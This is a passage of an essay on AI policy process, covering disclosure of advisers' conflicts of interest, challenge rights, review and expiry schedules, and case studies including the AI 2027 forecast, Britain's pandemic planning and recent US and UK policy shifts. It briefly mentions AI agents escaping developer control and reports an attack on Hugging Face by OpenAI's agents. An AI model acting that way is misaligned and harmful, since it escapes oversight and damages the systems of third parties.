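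Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Estimators discounted the advice too little, and their guesses became more scattered. The average guess in the last column looks accurate only because guesses that were far too high and far too low cancelled out. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes happened to be nearer the truth. A second experiment avoided this problem by having 261 people estimate house prices in Pittsburgh, with much better information. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that the estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

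The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, or may feel freer to mislead someone who "has been warned". The same team tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They found strong evidence for the second but mixed evidence for the first, because some advisers became more restrained.

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. In another experiment, people chose between two lotteries, and some advisers gained only if the person they advised chose the much worse one. When such an adviser recommended it, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward about rejecting it. The pressure eased when an outside source revealed the conflict, when people chose in private or when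 they had time to think. A department should therefore publish its advisers' interests itself, before the meeting, and make its decision after the advisers have left.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers care about their reputations or can be punished for bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically easy to catch an adviser lying. They argue that most real-life bias is unintentional and hard to spot. Both sides' results could apply to AI policy. Rivals can quickly expose a false statement about what a bill says, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, so that kind of advice is closer to the advice about the coin jars.

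Results outside the laboratory are mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews studies of laws that make drug companies reveal their payments to doctors. In Massachusetts, prescriptions for several types of drug fell. A federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies then paid more money to fewer doctors.

### Five of seventeen authors

The September 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* called for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy. It listed each of its 17 authors under a university or research institute and did not disclose their other interests. Casper and colleagues later pointed out that five of them had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and the others had co-founded World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl.

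A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article reflected their personal views. Casper and colleagues objected that it still didn't name the companies. They had a point, because readers couldn't tell from the note which premises to check.

A revised version with 20 authors and much fuller disclosure appeared in a scientific journal in July 2025. It gave outside roles for ten of them, including a part-time job at Meta and consulting for Nvidia, neither of which Casper and colleagues had listed. Some of these roles may have begun after the first version. The disclosure covered three of the original five, but gave nothing for Joelle Pineau, who had left Meta by then, or for Gaël Varoquaux, the co-founder of :probabl. It was inconsistent about old ties, since it mentioned another author's past consulting.

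The new version also dropped the demand for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy. It warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to delay action, and it recommended making large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices. The original had also favoured transparency, so this was partly a change of emphasis, and nothing shows that the criticism caused it.

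In a separate paper, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the article's lead author, Bommasani, cited Casper and colleagues on the AI industry's clear self-interest in policy. Bommasani wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that depends heavily on industry money, to help scientists reach agreement, and thought it could manage this conflict of interest much as it manages conflicts in peer review.

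Not disclosing the ties was a real failing. Someone with an industry interest would most obviously favour the premise that needless regulation is worse than delay. A reader who knew about the ties could have examined that premise first, and would have found that at least some authors with no listed company ties had endorsed it too. The same reader should also ask what Casper and colleagues are committed to, since they favour stronger rules.

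### Rules for advisers and staff

Governments and scientific bodies already have rules for these problems.

| Who | Main rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US federal advisory committees | A 1972 law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires membership that is "fairly balanced" in points of view. Most meetings are public. | The law doesn't say which points of view count. Members who represent an interest group usually file no financial disclosure. |
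| US National Academies, which advise the government on science | They publish the names of proposed members for comment. A member with a conflict may stay only if it is unavoidable and the Academies disclose it. | "Conflict" mainly means money. The rule concerns members, not donations to the Academies. |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Authors declare relevant interests, and the panel picks teams with a range of backgrounds. | The declarations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. |
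| Outside-paid staff in US government | In federal agencies, they may not work on matters that affect their own or their home employer's finances. Senate offices must report who pays them. | A funder that wants a policy but stands to make no money from it falls outside the financial test. |
| American think tanks | Charities report large donors to the tax authorities. | Most need not publish the names, so disclosure is largely voluntary. |

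Balance is the hardest of these ideas to apply. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the 1972 law, partly because its members all came from law enforcement. Few cases are that clear, and courts disagree about whether they can enforce the balance requirement. An AI committee with members from six companies and six universities might look balanced even if all 12 dismissed the possibility of catastrophe, or all 12 thought it was likely.

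Officials could instead balance a committee around the assumptions the policy depends on, so that at least one member has a reason to challenge each of them. For the publication law, they would want someone who doubts that dangerous models are coming, someone who doubts that publishing plans changes what companies do, and informed supporters of both claims. The two sides don't need equal numbers on every question, since that could make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one.

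According to Bommasani, IPCC authors try to reach agreement by discussion instead of voting, and their reports can record any dissent that remains. A committee on AI could do the same, so that the views of a member chosen for balance aren't left out of the final text.

Experiments give some support for hearing opposing advisers together. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to advice from someone with a conflict of interest when they also heard from an adviser without one. This happened only when people heard both at once, knew which adviser had the conflict and could see that the advice was clearly biased. Independent advisers are scarce in AI, where many experts have worked for a developer or taken money from a foundation with strong views. Two advisers with opposed interests may be the best a government can find, though the truth need not lie halfway between them.

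### Commitments that don't involve money

A person can have a strong stake in a conclusion without earning anything from it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that promotes AI legislation, wants particular laws but would not profit from them as a company might. A researcher who has warned of extinction for 20 years, or mocked the idea for as long, would lose face by changing sides. Cain and Banker declared no conflicts of interest in their article, correctly by the usual financial test, even though Cain was defending his own experiments against other people's.

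The National Academies and the IPCC generally treat strong views as bias rather than a conflict of interest, and try to balance them. This is sensible because excluding everyone with a firm opinion would remove most of the experts, but a committee can only balance the commitments it knows about.

A government can ask advisers about their public acts, such as open letters they have signed, campaigns they have led and estimates they have published. Asking about their private beliefs would be intrusive, and could become a religious or political test. Questions about public acts apply equally to a longtermist and a committed opponent of regulation. Asking whether an adviser belongs to a movement such as effective altruism is less useful, because people disagree about who belongs and members disagree with one another.

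### A disclosure form for an AI policy document

The form below should fit on one page at the front of a report, where readers will see it before the recommendations. The answers are for an imaginary paper supporting the publication law, but a paper opposing the law would use the same form.

| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Who paid for this work, and how much? | A foundation concerned about catastrophic risk paid $80,000, and the author's university paid $20,000. |
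| Did any of the money come through an intermediary? | Yes. The foundation gave it through a donor fund. |
| What jobs, shares, grants or consulting have the authors had in the past five years from anyone with a stake in AI policy? | One author earned $15,000 from an AI developer in 2024. Neither owns shares in AI companies. |
| Is any author discussing a future job with such a group? | No. |
| Who chose the question? | The foundation asked for work on catastrophic risk, and the authors chose to study safety plans. |
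| Who could edit, delay or block the paper? | The foundation commented on a draft but could not block it. |
| What relevant public positions have the authors taken? | One signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. |
| What relevant results did the authors leave out? | A survey of developers that received only four replies. |
| Which premise would these interests most favour, and who checked it? | That publishing plans makes developers manage risk better. An opponent of the law reviewed the evidence, and her comments are in the appendix. |

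## Answering challenges and revising the priority

A disclosure form helps a reader decide which premise to check first. If she thinks she has found a mistake, someone in government has to receive her objection, answer it and, if she is right, change the policy. Few governments have a procedure for this once a policy is in force.

### What a challenger needs

Officials can't give a reasoned answer to everyone who writes to them, so a government that wants to open an assumption to challenge first has to say who may challenge it. In Britain, the government replies to any petition on Parliament's website that gathers 10,000 signatures. American law lets affected people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published, though courts have mostly declined to enforce this. A rule for AI policy could combine the two, giving a right of challenge to anyone the policy directly affects and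 to any group of citizens above a set size. The right should cover people exposed to the danger as well as companies that pay for the precautions.

Officials need a deadline for replying to a challenge, and their reply must address its argument. British petitioners often get a few paragraphs restating the policy. In a useful reply, officials would identify the disputed premise, say whether they still accept it, and explain what that means for the policy.

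Someone independent of the authors should then judge the reply, because people who have spent a year on a document rarely conclude that it was wrong. Britain's Climate Change Committee, an expert body that Parliament created in 2008, is one model. It reports every year on whether the government is meeting its climate targets, and ministers must respond by a fixed date. The committee can't overrule ministers, but voters can compare its report with their response. A similar reviewer for AI would need access to secret evidence and a budget that the department under review doesn't control.

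Officials should also set dates for review and say in advance which signs would change their conclusion. Otherwise both sides can treat almost any event as proof that they were right. The signs need to be visible well before a catastrophe. The table gives examples for the publication law and for the policy of speed and light regulation.

| Premise | Sign that it may be wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
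| Developers that publish safety plans manage risk better. | After two years, they test their models no more than developers just below the threshold do. | Replace the duty with minimum standards, or repeal it. |
| Some models could soon help to cause a catastrophe. | Several generations of models give novices no measurable help with dangerous tasks. | Move staff and money to other AI problems. |
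| AI will change society slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. | AI models do most of the work of designing their successors. | Reopen the decision not to regulate. |
| New safety duties would cost American developers their lead. | Developers covered by California's law release models as quickly as before. | Stop using this premise against disclosure duties. |

### Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

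British pandemic planning before 2020 shows what can happen when a government publishes an assumption and nobody effectively challenges it. The 2017 National Risk Register estimated that a flu pandemic could kill 20,000 to 750,000 people in Britain, but that an outbreak of another new infectious disease might kill up to 100. By June 2023, official figures showed more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19.

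The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first findings, the *Module 1 report*, in July 2024. The report concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Hallett accepted that flu deserved priority because it was the biggest predictable threat from disease, but not to the effective exclusion of other diseases. Between 2002 and the arrival of COVID-19, four large outbreaks of dangerous diseases stopped short of becoming pandemics. Coronaviruses caused three of them, and British scientists had already recognised these viruses as a "clear and present danger".

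The assumption about flu also affected which public health systems Britain built. The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, said that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources. Planners who accepted this had little reason to prepare for large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain had no system for these measures that it could expand, and the government virtually abandoned the strategy.

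Hallett found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and didn't question it enough. Advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, and outsiders rarely checked their work. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry* reports that she called groupthink a "systemic flaw" among officials, experts and ministers. Governments had also failed to learn enough from earlier emergency exercises.

Several of Hallett's ten recommendations would make planning easier to challenge:

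- Assess a range of scenarios, and stop relying on a single reasonable worst case.
- Regularly bring in outside "red teams" to attack the evidence and advice.
- Reassess a UK-wide emergency strategy, and hold a pandemic exercise, at least every three years.
- Publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six.
- Report to each legislature on preparedness at least every three years.
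- Create an independent statutory body to advise the governments.

The other recommendations would put a cabinet-level committee, rather than one lead department, in charge of preparing for major emergencies, and improve how data is collected and shared. Hallett gave the four governments of the United Kingdom six months to respond. She published an update on their responses in January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. She has promised to monitor what they do, but an inquiry can't force a government to act.

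Hindsight makes the mistake look easier to avoid than it was. Two expert witnesses said it would be unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed. A red team in 2018 might have chosen another disease that never arrived. But it could have asked why the government had a strategy for only one kind of pandemic without having to predict the future. AI planners could make a similar mistake. A government that prepares only for criminals using a model to make a pathogen may have no plan for AI agents that escape their developer's control.

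### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story about AI companies automating their own research, with one ending in which AI kills almost everyone. It came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it. The group also published the models behind its dates, including the code for the one it used to estimate when AI would outperform the best human programmers.

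One part of that model used measurements of AI's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete in about half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Researchers had found that the horizon doubled every several months. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

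This choice greatly affects the result. If the first doubling takes five months, the first n doublings take 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months in total.

| Number of doublings | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 33 |
| 20 | 100 | 44 |
| 30 | 150 | 48 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 50 |

The last column also shows that the starting point matters little. A system whose time horizon is a million times shorter needs about 20 extra doublings to reach the same target. Those doublings add 100 months at a constant pace, but going from 10 doublings to 30 on the faster curve adds only about 15 months. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about AI's current abilities and still get almost the same date.

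The forecasters had reasons for the curve. An AI system that can do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year one, and a system that could do any task would have no finite limit on task length. These reasons support some acceleration, but they don't establish the 10% figure.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code in his spare time and published a long critique in June. *The practical value of flawed models* says his main target was the model's superexponential curve. Titotal also objected that the model fitted past data poorly and questioned its assumption about how much AI would speed up research before reaching the milestone.

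Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, checked titotal's (2025) *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* for errors before it appeared and released an updated model. Titotal wrote in the critique that the update resolved some of his objections but that most still stood. The forecasters replied that publishing even a flawed model lets others see where its estimates come from and criticise them. Another commentator, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

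The forecast dates also moved later. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 by the time the story appeared. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the April model had, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Their earlier treatment of this speedup was one of the choices titotal had disputed. Readers could see which premise had changed and how it affected the forecast, though this doesn't prove that he changed the forecasters' minds.

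Other forecasts have since moved in the opposite direction. Hashim and Irwin report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October 2026 that full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier estimate. They also quote the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose friend at Anthropic cited inside information in predicting that AI would beat humans at AI research within nine months. Patel replied that people who believe this should publish the evidence. Outsiders can test *AI 2027*'s curve by changing a line of code, but they can judge a private forecast only by how much they trust the person who made it.

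The forecasters answered titotal because they chose to. When a government forecast affects the law, getting an answer to a challenge shouldn't depend on the forecasters' goodwill.

### Three official changes of direction

When a government changes course, it should publish its reasons and say which premise changed. Three recent changes do this to different degrees.

#### The US repeal

President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's actions. A second order three days later said existing AI policies were barriers to American innovation, and a White House fact sheet called the old requirements unnecessarily burdensome.

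The published reason was therefore a causal claim about the cost of the rules. Developers had been reporting to the government for about a year, so officials could have published what the reports had cost and revealed. Neither of Trump's orders includes this information or any view on whether a catastrophe had become less likely. The second order required a review of measures taken under Biden's policy, but its purpose was to find those that conflicted with the goal of American dominance.

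A moral premise about which harms matter also changed. In July, the *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a government guide to managing AI risk. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that Trump took more than 16 months to issue a fuller AI order of his own.

#### Britain's new name

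In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also said its work would not change.

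The announcement included no new evidence about how likely any of these dangers were. The change was about which harms the government's AI specialists should work on, which is partly a moral question. There may be a good argument for leaving bias to other regulators, which already enforce equality and data protection law. If ministers had made that argument, citizens who worry about biased hiring software could have responded to it.

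#### From "hoax" to task force

On 14 September 2026 Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". ABC News reports that he argued that limits on AI would please China and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The second argument is about who can control the danger, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is none.

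Two weeks later Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for a lunch about AI risks. Within hours he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). AI executives also signed a voluntary accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

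Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its stated purpose is to keep America's lead in AI and protect Americans' interests (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

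A president certain that AI could never escape human control wouldn't need a report on controlling it, so the forecast premise seems to have weakened. The task force's stated purpose doesn't acknowledge this. New evidence may explain the change, though the best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, happened two months before Trump's posts. Public opinion may also explain it. Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation. A president may reasonably respond to voters, but their views don't show how dangerous AI is, so he should say whether evidence or politics changed his policy.

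The report could supply the missing reasons, but the science council writing it is not fully independent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) announced that two of the president's advisers would chair the council. Its appointees include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*. On the day of the "hoax" posts, Huang and Trump agreed on the phone that there was too much alarm about AI. The council could still write a fair report, and an outside review would help show that it had.

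The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but one of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to report incidents. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If officials published the number of reports and said in advance what number would make them reconsider regulation, the reports could serve as the observable signs that the policy lacks.

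### Review dates, expiry clauses and courts

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions contain the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The legislature has to pass any change.

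Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to provide for replacing a measure as well as updating its value. The department could, for example, recommend a test based on what models can do instead of how much computation they used. But its annual review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-person threshold in that definition isn't regularly reviewed.

SB 53 requires more explanation from companies than from the state. A large developer must review its safety framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Officials could apply the same rule to their own assumptions.

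In the European Union, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold unless the European Parliament or national governments object. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider its decision that a model poses systemic risk, but it must wait six months and give new, detailed and objective reasons. These conditions limit repeated requests. Members of the public who think the Commission has overlooked a dangerous model have no equivalent right to request a reassessment.

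An expiry clause goes further, because the law lapses unless legislators renew it, but such clauses have a mixed record. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Britain's Coronavirus Act put a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Members had to accept or reject those powers together, which made it hard to challenge any single one.

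An expiry date guarantees that legislators will decide whether to renew a law, but not that they will review it carefully. They can improve the review by requiring an independent report on the law's effects several months before the vote. A government that declines to regulate catastrophic risk has no law that can expire, so it should also set a date for reconsidering that decision.

Courts can sometimes force a government to explain a change in policy. In 1983 the US Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car safety rule, partly because the agency had not explained why it dropped a requirement for airbags. In 2009 the court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons, and that the agency must explain itself in more detail if it now contradicts its earlier findings of fact. This standard is close to the test applied above, but the administrative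 law behind it covers agencies and not the president, so opponents could not have used it against Trump's revocation of Biden's order. Judges are also better at checking whether an agency considered the evidence than at deciding whether its forecast about AI is right.

### How often to reopen a decision

Frequent reviews take staff time, make it hard for companies to plan, and favour groups that can afford to send lawyers to every round. Infrequent reviews leave mistakes in place. A simple calculation shows how to balance these drawbacks.

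Suppose each review costs R, new mistakes appear λ times a year, and each one costs E a year until the next review corrects it. If reviews happen every T years, a mistake lasts for half that time on average, so the expected yearly cost is

R ÷ T + λET ÷ 2

This is lowest when

T = √(2R ÷ λE)

For example, suppose a review costs $2 million and a mistake costs $20 million a year. The best interval between reviews is about eight months if a new mistake appears every two years, and about 15 months if one appears every eight years. Reviews need to be only twice as frequent when mistakes appear four times as often. SB 53's annual review therefore looks reasonable for a fast-moving technology, and Hallett's three-year interval may suit a field that changes more slowly.

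The formula optimistically assumes that a review finds every mistake and adds no new ones. False alarms can also cause lasting damage. Hallett warns that unnecessary alarms about disease make people cynical about serious threats and can cause disruption out of proportion to the harm from an actual outbreak. A challenge should therefore not automatically suspend a policy, whether the policy restricts AI or leaves it alone. The reviewer could recommend a temporary change if waiting would probably cause serious harm.

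The calculation also fails for mistakes that nobody can undo. A government can repeal a needless reporting duty, but it can't reverse a catastrophe that kills millions of people. Some precautions are hard to reverse too, such as a surveillance system that officials come to rely on. In these cases, officials should start a review as soon as one of the agreed signs appears.

Moral premises need a different review schedule, because new data won't settle them. Officials could put the moral question to a new random sample of citizens every few years, or sooner if the choice changes, for instance because a precaution has become much more expensive. In the meantime, they could update compute thresholds and forecasts without reopening that question.
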